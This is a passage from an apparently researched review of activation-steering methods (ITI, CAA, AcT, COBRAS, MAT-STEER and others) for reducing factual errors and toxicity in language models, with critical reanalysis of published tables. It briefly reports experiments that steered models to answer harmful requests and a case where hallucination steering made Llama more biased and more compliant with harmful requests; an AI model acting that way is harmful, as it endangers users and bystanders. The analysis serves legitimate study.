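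The researchers paired the questions in TruthfulQA with their true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 examples, and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. ITI shifts only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting:

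new output = output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction. With α at 15, each chosen head's output moves by 15 standard deviations. The shift is the same for every token, so it takes almost no extra computation.

The table shows the original results. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded the written answers, and the combined score is the truthful percentage multiplied by the informative percentage. The last column is the multiple-choice score MC1.

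| Model | ITI | Truthful | Combined score | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | yes | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, sample answers in the prompt | no | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, sample answers in the prompt | yes | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | no | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca | yes | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | no | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
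| Vicuna | yes | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% is in the combined score, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain in truthfulness. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, because about 98% of its steered answers still counted as informative (the combined score divided by the truthful percentage). It matters more for Vicuna, whose informative share fell from 93% to 84%. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often.

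A control with random directions supports the method. Shifting the heads in a random direction gave LLaMA-7B a combined score of 31.2%, while the difference of means gave 42.3% under the same conditions. The probe's own direction, which best separates true answers from false ones, reached only 34.8%, so a direction that detects false answers well does not necessarily prevent them well.

The practical case for ITI is weaker. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt improved LLaMA-7B more than ITI did with the same 5% of the questions, and adding ITI to that prompt gained only two more points. ITI's directions also all came from TruthfulQA, although from different questions than those in the test, so they could include whatever style the benchmark's true answers share.

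It is also unclear which attention heads to shift. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced ITI's linear probes with a nonlinear method, and the two methods' 48 highest-ranked heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly overlapped. The paper reports that its selection improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% relative to ITI, so a head's probe accuracy seems to be a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

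### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) shifts the activation of a whole layer, without searching for individual heads. Panickssery and colleagues built each pair from a multiple-choice question with two options, ending one copy with "A" and the other with "B". The copies differ by a single letter, so most other differences cancel out. CAA averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt.

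The researchers tried steering at every layer of two instruction-tuned Llama 2 models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the effect dropped steeply when they steered at about layer 17 or later, perhaps because earlier layers had already used the relevant information.

One of their seven directions is for hallucination. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 questions used to derive it, some of which contain a false assumption. One such question is what evidence there is that the Marauder's Map, an object from the Harry Potter books, influenced the United States' entry into the First World War. Of its two answers, one rejects the assumption and the other invents details about the map's military value.

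On 50 new questions, subtracting the direction lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of choosing the hallucinated answer from 54% to 42%. An instruction to be accurate and think critically lowered it to 47%, and adding the direction raised it to 78%. GPT-4 also rated written answers for hallucination on a scale of 0 to 10, and the smaller model's average score fell from 3.3 to 2.6.

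For example, one question was about Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books. The smaller model described the traditional fillings of "book tacos" when the direction was added, but answered that the idea was not accurate and that tacos normally use corn or flour tortillas when it was subtracted.

### Mapping one distribution onto another

ITI and CAA both move every activation by a fixed amount. This can overshoot if the wanted and unwanted activations differ in spread as well as in average. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B. Its method, activation transport (AcT), maps one whole distribution of activations onto the other.

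The main version treats each number in the activation separately. It sorts the unwanted values a and the wanted values b, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line:

T(a) = ω × a + β

ω = Σ (aᵢ − mean(a)) × (bᵢ − mean(b)) / Σ (aᵢ − mean(a))²

β = mean(b) − ω × mean(a)

Suppose the unwanted values are 0, 2 and 4, and the wanted values are 5, 6 and 7. The means are 2 and 6, so a fixed shift adds 4 to each unwanted value. AcT gives ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 5.

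| Unwanted value | Paired wanted value | After a fixed shift | After AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The fixed shift puts two of the three values outside the wanted range, while AcT puts all three inside it. If both sets had the same spread, ω would be 1 and the two methods would give the same results.

The strength λ runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the old value with the new one:

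new a = (1 − λ) × a + λ × T(a)

At λ = 1, the value moves exactly to its target, so a developer has less need to search for a safe strength. When suppressing a trait, AcT also leaves values outside the range of the unwanted examples unchanged, so a value of 6 in the example would stay at 6. AcT fits one layer at a time and runs the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next, because each shift changes what later layers receive.

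AcT reproduces the target distribution of activations more exactly, but it cannot separate truth from other differences between the true and false examples. If the true answers in the fitting data contain more hedging than the false ones, a perfect map would also reproduce the hedging.

### Steering only when the input is familiar

AcT's limit on values is a crude way of avoiding changes to unfamiliar input. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (COBRAS; Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method, a "support gate" that weakens steering when a prompt is unlike the data used for fitting, as might happen if someone fits a direction on questions about myths and then uses the model for mathematics.

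COBRAS compares activations by the angle between them. The closeness of a prompt's activation x to a fitted example h is

K(x, h) = exp(−angle(x, h)² / 2b)

where b sets how quickly closeness fades. The method then adds up the closeness to all unwanted examples, does the same for all wanted ones, and multiplies the two sums:

support(x) = [Σ wⱼ K(x, hⱼ⁻)] × [Σ wᵢ K(x, hᵢ⁺)]

The weights w come from an earlier step that fits a route from the unwanted activations to the wanted ones. Because the terms are multiplied, a prompt has high support only if it lies near both unwanted and wanted examples.

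To decide what counts as low, COBRAS compares the prompt with a reference set of familiar prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts that have more support, the gate is

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p at 0.9, a prompt with less support than 80% of the reference set gets full steering. A prompt with less support than 95% of the set gets half, since 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, and one with less support than the entire set gets none. COBRAS computes g once, from the last token of the prompt, and uses it for the whole reply.

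Another factor weakens steering when an activation already points in the wanted direction. It equals 1 / (1 + exp(2κc)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the difference of means, and κ sets how sharply the factor changes. With κ = 2, the factor is 0.88 when c is −0.5 and 0.12 when c is 0.5.

In COBRAS, the direction of the shift also depends on the prompt, because the method pulls the activation towards nearby wanted examples and away from nearby unwanted ones. It adds 32% to generation time with all the fitting data, or 7% with a quarter of the data and fewer steps.

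The gate protects answers to unfamiliar prompts from unwanted changes, but it also prevents COBRAS from correcting errors in them. If the fitting data consists of TruthfulQA's myths, a question about the founding of a Colombian municipality may have little in common with them, and COBRAS will then leave the model's answer nearly unchanged. The gate also can't detect whether the model is about to make a mistake, because it measures only whether the prompt resembles the examples.

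Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, come closer to detecting the mistake itself. At each layer, a classifier estimates the probability g that a token's activation belongs with the unwanted examples and not with a neutral control set. Their method then applies any existing steering function T in proportion:

new h = (1 − g) × h + g × T(h)

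This method suits toxicity because the classifier can react as soon as the text turns abusive. To use it against factual errors, developers would need a classifier that recognises false statements from activations. The probes in *PARALLAX* did this on some sets of answers but not on others.

### What a truthfulness direction changes

A fixed direction shifts the model's activations the same way for every question, so it cannot supply both the year Google was founded (1998) and the capital of Washington state (Olympia). It can increase the number of right answers only by changing how the rest of the model uses the facts it has stored.

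Li and colleagues argue that this is possible because models "know" more than they write. Their evidence is that probes of LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers. The comparison favors the probes, because they classify finished answers and would be right half the time by guessing. The audit of TruthfulQA also showed that wording alone can reveal which answers are true, and a probe might pick up the same cues. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe sometimes ranked a right answer first although the model had never produced it. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge, but the experiment did not involve steering.

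If ITI improved recall, it should also help with ordinary facts. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the TruthfulQA directions to other benchmarks without adjustment. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4 for 46.6% of questions without ITI and 51.3% with it. On TriviaQA, the figure rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. Both gains are small, and 51.3% is about what guessing between two options would achieve. The model also did not have to produce the answers itself.

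Inference-time intervention helped with most categories of question in TruthfulQA, with no clear pattern. But nearly all of the categories are about misconceptions, so this result does not settle whether the method reduces factual errors more generally.

The CAA hallucination direction was built from examples that contrast accepting a false assumption with rejecting it, and it seems to affect the model's willingness to accept one. It did not improve recall. On 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, subtracting the direction lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability for the right answer from 63% to 57%. Panickssery and colleagues describe steering's effect on MMLU as insignificant, but this was the largest drop in their results. Subtracting several unrelated directions also caused drops, so part of this one may reflect general damage to the model's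 performance.

The clearest evidence is that shifting activations changes how readily a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often match one of these directions to a recognisable feature of the text.

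"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, one direction was active almost only for known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only for unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

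They then steered the instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost every time, and adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly rarer. Changing the weights so that the model could no longer add anything to its activations along the unknown-name direction made refusals much rarer. As a control, they steered with ten random directions from the dictionary.

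Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the known-name direction was added. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

Neither direction added any facts. The known-name direction made the model act as if it could recall facts about Wilson Brown, but it had none to recall. The unknown-name direction can also block recall, because it reduces how much later attention heads attend to the name when they retrieve facts about it. Steering with it would probably lower the hallucination rate on HalluLens' invented animals, but it could also reduce the number of correct answers about real ones. Recognising a name also doesn't guarantee that the model knows a particular fact about the person, such as a researcher's birthday.

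In its work on persona vectors, Anthropic treats hallucination as a character trait, like sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, an automated procedure starts with only a plain-language description of a trait and derives its vector from contrasting examples. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far activations lie along the vector, and can perhaps use the vector to correct a trait that further training has introduced by accident.

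A direction derived from a description of making things up should reflect a general tendency to fabricate, because the description mentions no particular fact. Subtracting that direction could be useful if it makes a model answer "I don't know", but it would not supply the missing answer. A fixed direction is more likely to reduce toxicity than factual errors, because toxicity is mostly a matter of wording.

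Shifting activations along a direction can also change which information a model relies on. Zhan and colleagues steered models towards either the supplied text or their stored knowledge when the two conflicted. As with context-aware decoding, following the text more closely does not necessarily reduce factual errors.

### Differences between inputs and models

Steering can produce an average gain even if it does nothing or makes the answer worse on many questions. Dalili and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *Steering off Course* by Da Silva and others (2025), that found steering unreliable across inputs, prompts and models, with unwanted side effects. They also cite Braun and others (2025) for evidence that a direction can be unreliable even on the kind of data that produced it.

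In the CAA results, subtracting the hallucination direction at layer 13 lowered the probability of the hallucinated answer by 42 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, from 81% to 39%, but by only 12 points in the 13-billion-parameter one. The method and questions were the same for both models.

Adding the sycophancy direction should make a model more sycophantic, but on multiple-choice questions it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 69% to 62% in the smaller model and from 63% to 60% in the larger one. This conflicts with the paper's claim that CAA consistently steers multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours. Adding the direction did have the intended effect on the smaller model's written answers, where the average sycophancy rating from GPT-4 rose from 0.6 to 1.3 out of 10.

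Effects also varied by subject. Panickssery and colleagues expected a less sycophantic model to repeat fewer misconceptions, so they subtracted the sycophancy direction and tested the larger model on TruthfulQA. The average probability of the true answer, out of two options, rose from 60% to 62%. It rose from 73% to 84% in the misinformation category, but fell from 72% to 66% for religion and from 73% to 68% for stereotypes. Some categories contain few questions, so part of this variation is probably due to chance.

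Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns but weaker effects when they repeated their steering experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, they had used very strong shifts, about twice as long as the activation itself. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the results do not show whether such directions would work as well in the largest commercial systems.

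Directions found in a base model still seem to work after instruction tuning. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, and Panickssery and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Llama 2 with directions from its base version. But an instruction-tuned model may make fewer errors for a direction to correct.

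## The same techniques tested on factual errors and on toxicity

Several studies have tried one steering method on both truthfulness and toxicity. Their results bear on three separate questions:

- Does a method work on both faults when researchers fit it to each one separately?
- Does an intervention fitted to one fault help or harm the other?
- Can a model run both interventions at once?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply the same answer to the others. For example, a procedure for finding directions may work for both factual errors and toxicity even if the truthfulness direction has no effect on toxicity.

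Studies that test only one target cannot answer any of the three questions. For example, *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) introduced FLORAIN and compared it with inference-time intervention (ITI) and fine-tuning at getting truthful answers from three Llama models. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), FLORAIN moves activations into an ellipsoid around the average of the desirable ones. The method isn't specific to truth, but only a test on toxic text could show whether it also reduces toxicity.

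### Fitting a method to each fault separately

Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple fitted activation transport (AcT) separately to reduce toxicity and to raise truthfulness. They compared it with ActAdd, which takes its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts; AurA, which turns down individual neurons according to how well each separates toxic from non-toxic text; and a version of ITI. For truthfulness, the table gives MC1, one of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores.

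| Model | Method | Toxicity divided by | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 1 | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ActAdd | 1.1 | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | AurA | 2.0 | 21.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ITI | 5.6 | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | AcT | 7.5 | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1 | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ActAdd | 1.0 | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | AurA | 3.1 | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | ITI | 3.6 | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | AcT | 4.3 | 33.2% |

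AcT raised MC1 by 4.95 percentage points on Gemma and 7.76 on Llama, increasing the scores by factors of 1.24 and 1.30. Apple's web page about the work wrongly calls these truthfulness gains "a 4.9x and 7.5x increase". Even with AcT, Llama ranked a false answer first on two-thirds of the questions.

AcT and ITI therefore reduced both toxicity and factual errors, while AurA cut toxicity by a factor of two to three but left MC1 almost unchanged. One possible reason is that AurA can only turn neurons down. That may be enough to suppress toxic text, because almost any other continuation is acceptable, but correcting a false answer requires producing a true one.

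Dalili and colleagues ran a broader comparison when they introduced COBRAS. They fitted eight steering methods to half of TruthfulQA's questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Separately, they fitted the same methods to 10,000 online comments from Jigsaw, half of them toxic, and tested them on 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A judge model graded the TruthfulQA answers, and Perspective scored the toxicity. The four steered models were all base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

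The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. ODESteer moves an activation along a curved path in small steps, and SphericalSteer changes an activation's direction but not its length. The columns for uninformative and false answers are calculated from the published percentages by subtraction.

| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | False | Toxicity score | Perplexity after detoxification |
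|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 2.1% | 54.9% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
| AcT | 51.0% | 2.1% | 46.9% | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| ITI | 53.6% | 3.7% | 42.7% | 0.190 | 18.7 |
| CAA | 61.0% | 7.1% | 31.9% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 4.8% | 32.7% | 0.124 | 19.8 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 0.123 | 23.0 |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% | 0.107 | 20.1 |

SphericalSteer produced the fewest false answers, but about half of its gain in truthfulness came from answers that told the user nothing useful. Its share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 76.0%. Uninformative answers account for about a third of COBRAS's gain. ODESteer gave almost as many true and informative answers as SphericalSteer, and few uninformative ones.

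COBRAS limits evasive answers partly by steering less when an activation already points in the wanted direction. In a version with somewhat different settings, removing this factor raised the share of truthful answers from 74.8% to 81.5% but cut the share of informative answers from 88.2% to 52.1%. Only 34.3% of answers were then both truthful and informative, fewer than with no steering.

Detoxification can fail in a similar way, by wrecking the text. On Falcon-7B, contrastive activation addition (CAA) lowered the toxicity score from 0.255 to 0.076, by far the best result for that model, but perplexity rose from 15.4 to 75.6. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case and point out that random sentences are not toxic. When they applied CAA to every layer of DeepSeek-7B, the share of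 toxic continuations fell from 4.3% to 0.07%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell to about chance.

Their own method, LinEAS, fits the shifts for all layers together rather than one layer at a time. Trained on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, it cut Gemma 2 2B's toxic continuations from 4.0% to 0.7% and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than a point. ITI reached 1.2% and AcT 1.6% under the same conditions, so AcT's lead over ITI in Apple's earlier results depends on the set-up. Adding an instruction before the text to continue it in a non-toxic way raised the share of toxic continuations in three of the four models. In the original ITI experiments, by contrast, sample answers in the prompt improved truthfulness more than steering did.

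COBRAS reduced toxicity by a similar proportion in every model that Dalili and colleagues tested, while its effect on truthfulness varied widely.

| Model | Truthful and informative | Toxicity score | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% → 40.3% | 0.255 → 0.138 | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% → 66.4% | 0.207 → 0.096 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% → 68.1% | 0.218 → 0.107 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% → 69.7% | 0.194 → 0.114 | 41% |

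Qwen gave the most truthful and informative answers before steering, and steering improved its answers the least. Steering still reduced its toxicity by two-fifths. If newer models also repeat fewer myths before steering, we should expect a small gain in truthfulness from them too.

The toxicity score fell in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight methods and four models, and the share of truthful and informative answers rose in 28. On Llama and Mistral, the methods rank in nearly the same order on both tests (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the correlation is only about 0.4 on Qwen and 0.3 on Falcon. On Qwen, SphericalSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.129 but also lowered the share of truthful and informative answers, from 64.8% to 61.4%.

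So one method can work on both faults, with some exceptions, as long as truthfulness means avoiding popular myths. Dalili and colleagues chose the strength of COBRAS for each model after trying a range of values on TruthfulQA, and for the other methods they report the best of several strengths. Both choices can make the gains look larger than they are.

### Effects on ordinary facts and on mathematics

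Dalili and colleagues tested whether the truthfulness intervention also helps with ordinary facts by applying it, without refitting, to TriviaQA and to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model scored the accepted answers and one false answer, so it did not have to recall anything. A question counted as correct if an accepted answer had the highest probability.

They kept COBRAS's support gate on for these tests. A higher gate setting lets more steering through.

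| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% |
| Gate at 0.6 | 62.1% | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Gate at 0.7 | 63.6% | 65.6% | 86.8% |
| Gate at 0.8 | 65.4% | 62.9% | 86.0% |
| Gate at 0.9 | 66.3% | 60.3% | 84.5% |

The model did better on myths and worse on search queries as the intervention was allowed to act more. Mistral showed the same pattern with smaller losses, and Qwen's scores on ordinary facts did not change. Across the three models and four gate settings, the largest improvement on either set of ordinary facts was 0.1 points.

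Dalili and colleagues write that the gains "transfer with minimal disruption to closely related QA capabilities". Disruption was minimal at the stricter settings, but the gains did not transfer, whereas ITI produced small gains on the same two tests.

The effects on mathematics were far worse. With the gate switched off, COBRAS reached its headline score of 68.1% on Llama, but the model solved only 1.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 48.7% before steering. The next table compares four methods with and without a simpler gate, which weakens steering when a prompt is far from the unwanted examples.

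| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | GSM8K, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | – | – |
| CAA | 61.0% | 15.8% | 58.6% | 48.9% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 20.4% | 58.2% | 49.5% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 1.0% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 47.7% |

Gating restored mathematics performance but lowered TruthfulQA scores by two to four and a half points, which seems a worthwhile trade-off. It works because mathematics problems look very different from questions about myths, in this case partly due to the worked examples in the mathematics prompts. But the simpler gate can be fragile. Raising its cut-off from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the steered Llama's GSM8K score from 47.5% to 11.6%.

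These tests all measured models steered for truthfulness. Apple also reported MMLU scores after steering to reduce toxicity, which allows a limited comparison. On Llama 3 8B, AcT lowered MMLU by 0.8 points when fitted to toxicity and 0.6 when fitted to truthfulness. On Gemma, the losses were 1.8 and 1.6 points. The two kinds of steering seem to lower MMLU by similar amounts, at least at those strengths.

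### Steering against one fault and measuring the other

The most direct test would fit a method to truthfulness and measure the toxicity of the model's output, then fit it to toxicity and measure truthfulness. Neither the AcT nor the COBRAS comparison includes this test. The closest substitute is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which steered three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and checked for side effects on 17 datasets.

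They used five methods, among them CAA and one that removes a direction from the activations. Their targets included extrinsic hallucination, tested with HalluLens' questions about Wikipedia pages, and intrinsic hallucination, tested with FaithEval. They also steered against explicit bias, measured by asking models to agree or disagree with toxic statements from ToxiGen, and against implicit bias in questions that invite stereotypes. Another set of experiments made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so it is not evidence about detoxification.

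The extrinsic hallucination results are the most relevant here because those questions test recall, which TruthfulQA does not. Steering barely changed the scores for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, CAA and one other method raised the score by about 50% relative to the unsteered model. The score is the share of prompts without a hallucination, so refusals could account for some of the increase.

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with a measure they call entanglement:

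entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers all datasets except the target. Because squaring removes the sign, the measure shows how much results on those datasets changed, but not whether they got worse. A model that gains ten points on one test and loses ten on another gets the same value, 10, as a model that loses ten on both.

They also divide each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. Entanglement is never negative, so a negative ratio means that the target itself got worse, not that there were more side effects than improvement, as they state. On this reading, steering against hallucination made hallucination worse on average with four of the five methods in Gemma, although it helped with all five in Llama and Qwen. Steering against bias helped in 13 of 15 cases, but the improvements stayed below 20%.

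The written account of side effects is inconsistent. It states that successful hallucination steering "generally produces minimal side effects", then describes "wild fluctuations" in implicit bias and political views after steering against intrinsic hallucination in Gemma and Llama. The fluctuations were largest without a check that rejects directions that disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts. The specific findings are a better guide than the general claim:

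- Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right, although the target was the same.
- When the intervention was active only on prompts that seemed relevant, Llama still became far more explicitly biased, and more willing to answer harmful requests.
- Steering against bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen, in ways that Siu and colleagues could not predict.

The result for Llama comes closest to a direct answer, and it is a reason for caution, because an intervention that made the model more faithful to its input also made it agree with more toxic statements. One possible explanation is that the intervention made the model more likely to go along with whatever its prompt contains, which may include insults as well as documents. Siu and colleagues leave the cause open, and the effect did not appear in every model. Agreeing with a toxic statement is also different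 from writing one, so these results do not show how rude the steered models would be in conversation.

Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% in every case. A developer who checked only such tests for side effects would have missed the changes in bias.

### Steering against both faults at once

The simplest way to pursue both targets is to add two directions together. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* describes this as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each trait. Whether the sum works depends on the angle between them. Suppose each direction has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Adding both moves the activation along each direction by

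1 + c

If the directions are at right angles, c is 0 and each trait shifts by the intended amount. If c is −0.5, each shifts by only half that amount, because the two shifts partly cancel. If c is 0.5, each shifts by one and a half times the intended amount, which may be too much.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, designed a method called MAT-STEER around this problem. It learns one vector θ for each of three attributes (truthfulness, toxicity and bias) and a gate G that decides how much of each vector a token receives:

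new h = h + Σ G(h) × θ

G(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Each attribute has its own weights w and number b. Training makes the steered activations of bad examples resemble those of good ones, comparing whole distributions and not just averages. It also pushes the gates towards zero on good examples, so that the method does not change them, and keeps most gates closed on bad ones. It penalises any pair of vectors that are not at right angles. Finally, the method rescales each activation to its original length.

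The table shows multiple-choice scores before and after this joint intervention. BBQ is a test of social stereotypes.

| Model | TruthfulQA (MC2) | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 49.9% → 61.9% | 48.1% → 57.6% | 51.8% → 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 51.2% → 62.4% | 50.0% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.1% → 64.4% | 52.3% → 60.4% | 56.7% → 62.6% |

MAT-STEER raised all nine scores, and on each one it beat every alternative that Nguyen and colleagues tried. ITI, fitted to the same mixture of data, brought the base Llama model to only 52.7% on TruthfulQA and 52.6% on ToxiGen. So one intervention can improve scores on both benchmarks.

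It is less clear how much this means for users. Nguyen and colleagues measured toxicity by the model's choices in a multiple-choice test, not by what it writes. If the test offers two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would achieve, and 57.6% is not much higher. MC2 can rise even if the same false answer still ranks highest. When the base Llama model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, 46.0% of them shared more wording with true reference answers than with false ones under MAT-STEER, compared with 45.2% under the best rival steering method and 41.6% under ITI. MAT-STEER's lead over the best rival was much narrower here than in the multiple-choice test.

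Nguyen and colleagues also scored each dataset separately, so the results do not show how often a single reply was both true and inoffensive. They do not report a version of MAT-STEER fitted to truthfulness alone, which would have shown how much truthfulness falls when the intervention has other targets too.

The MAT-STEER paper credits part of the gain to choosing the right tokens. On TruthfulQA, MAT-STEER scores 61.9%, against 58.1% for steering every token. But the unsteered scores in that comparison are Qwen's, although they are labeled as Llama's. If the other rows are Qwen's too, the comparison mixes two models.

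They also report that MAT-STEER raised accuracy on FaithEval's passages with false statements to 56.9%, and describe this as resistance to misleading text. But their examples conflict on what counts as correct. In one, the right answer is that leaves grow at the top of trees to capture sunlight, which contradicts the passage. In another, it is that branches float because wood is magnetic, which follows the passage. It is therefore unclear whether the model became more truthful or more likely to follow the passage.

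Vectors at right angles can still have overlapping effects, because later layers combine them. For example, a joint intervention could improve both scores just by making the model answer "I have no comment" more often, and multiple-choice tests would not reveal this.

Combining two separately fitted interventions seems harder. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tried this with topics such as football and elephants in Gemma 2 2B. A single AcT intervention produced its topic 82% of the time. When two were applied, both topics appeared in 1.3% of the texts, compared with about 67% if the interventions had worked independently. With LinEAS, both topics appeared in at most 19% of the texts, slightly more than the 17% from asking for both in the prompt. A likely reason is that each intervention was fitted on unsteered activations, and the first one changes the activations that the second receives.

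The result concerns topics rather than faults such as toxicity and factual errors, and suppressing abuse while correcting a myth may be easier than fitting an elephant and a football match into one story. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that developers can combine existing toxicity and truthfulness interventions without changing them.

### Putting the two gains on one scale

It is tempting to ask whether these methods reduce toxicity more than they reduce factual errors. The answer depends on the arithmetic. These are the changes that COBRAS produced in two models, each as a percentage of the starting value:

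| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | −51% | −41% |
| False answers | −69% | −23% |
| Answers that were not both truthful and informative | −44% | −14% |

On Llama, COBRAS reduced falsehood more than toxicity if evasive answers count as successes, but less if they count as failures. On Qwen, it reduced toxicity more than falsehood whichever way evasive answers are counted.

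AcT's results on Gemma 2 2B can also support opposite conclusions, depending on whether changes are measured as factors or in percentage points. Toxicity fell by a factor of 7.5, while the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked a false answer highest fell by a factor of only 1.07, from 79% to 74%. However, large factors are easier to achieve when the starting rate is low. If about 4% of Gemma's continuations were toxic at the start, as in the LinEAS experiments, AcT reduced toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points, less than its five-point gain on TruthfulQA.

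Neither TruthfulQA's questions nor the toxic prompts in the COBRAS experiments represent what people usually ask a chatbot. Comparing the effects on factual errors and toxicity on a common scale would require counting false statements and abusive replies per thousand ordinary requests, before and after the intervention, and then judging how many false statements are as bad as one abusive reply. That judgement would differ between a medical service and a children's game.

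## What remains of the factual gains under stricter testing

Most of the gains in truthfulness described so far come from base models, and many were measured with only a single judge model or a multiple-choice score. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, accepted at the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks 2026) tested several of the same techniques on instruction-tuned models under stricter conditions.

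### Sun's controlled study

Sun tested five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned, on TruthfulQA, the question-answering part of HaluEval, and TriviaQA. The 15 methods include DoLa, inference-time intervention (ITI), contrastive decoding, three small trained add-ons, different temperature and top-p settings, and prompts that make the model reason or revise.

The study's add-ons were trained on HaluEval, not TruthfulQA, so they could not memorise the main test. Two judge models graded the answers, using several versions of the grading prompt. Sun compared every method with simply changing the temperature or top-p, and ran separate comparisons on answers of similar length and on answers that were not refusals. Sun also calculated confidence intervals and repeated runs with three random seeds. Changing only the seed moved scores by about 1.3 points in either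 direction.

The widest comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 questions from TruthfulQA.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Temperature 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 61% |
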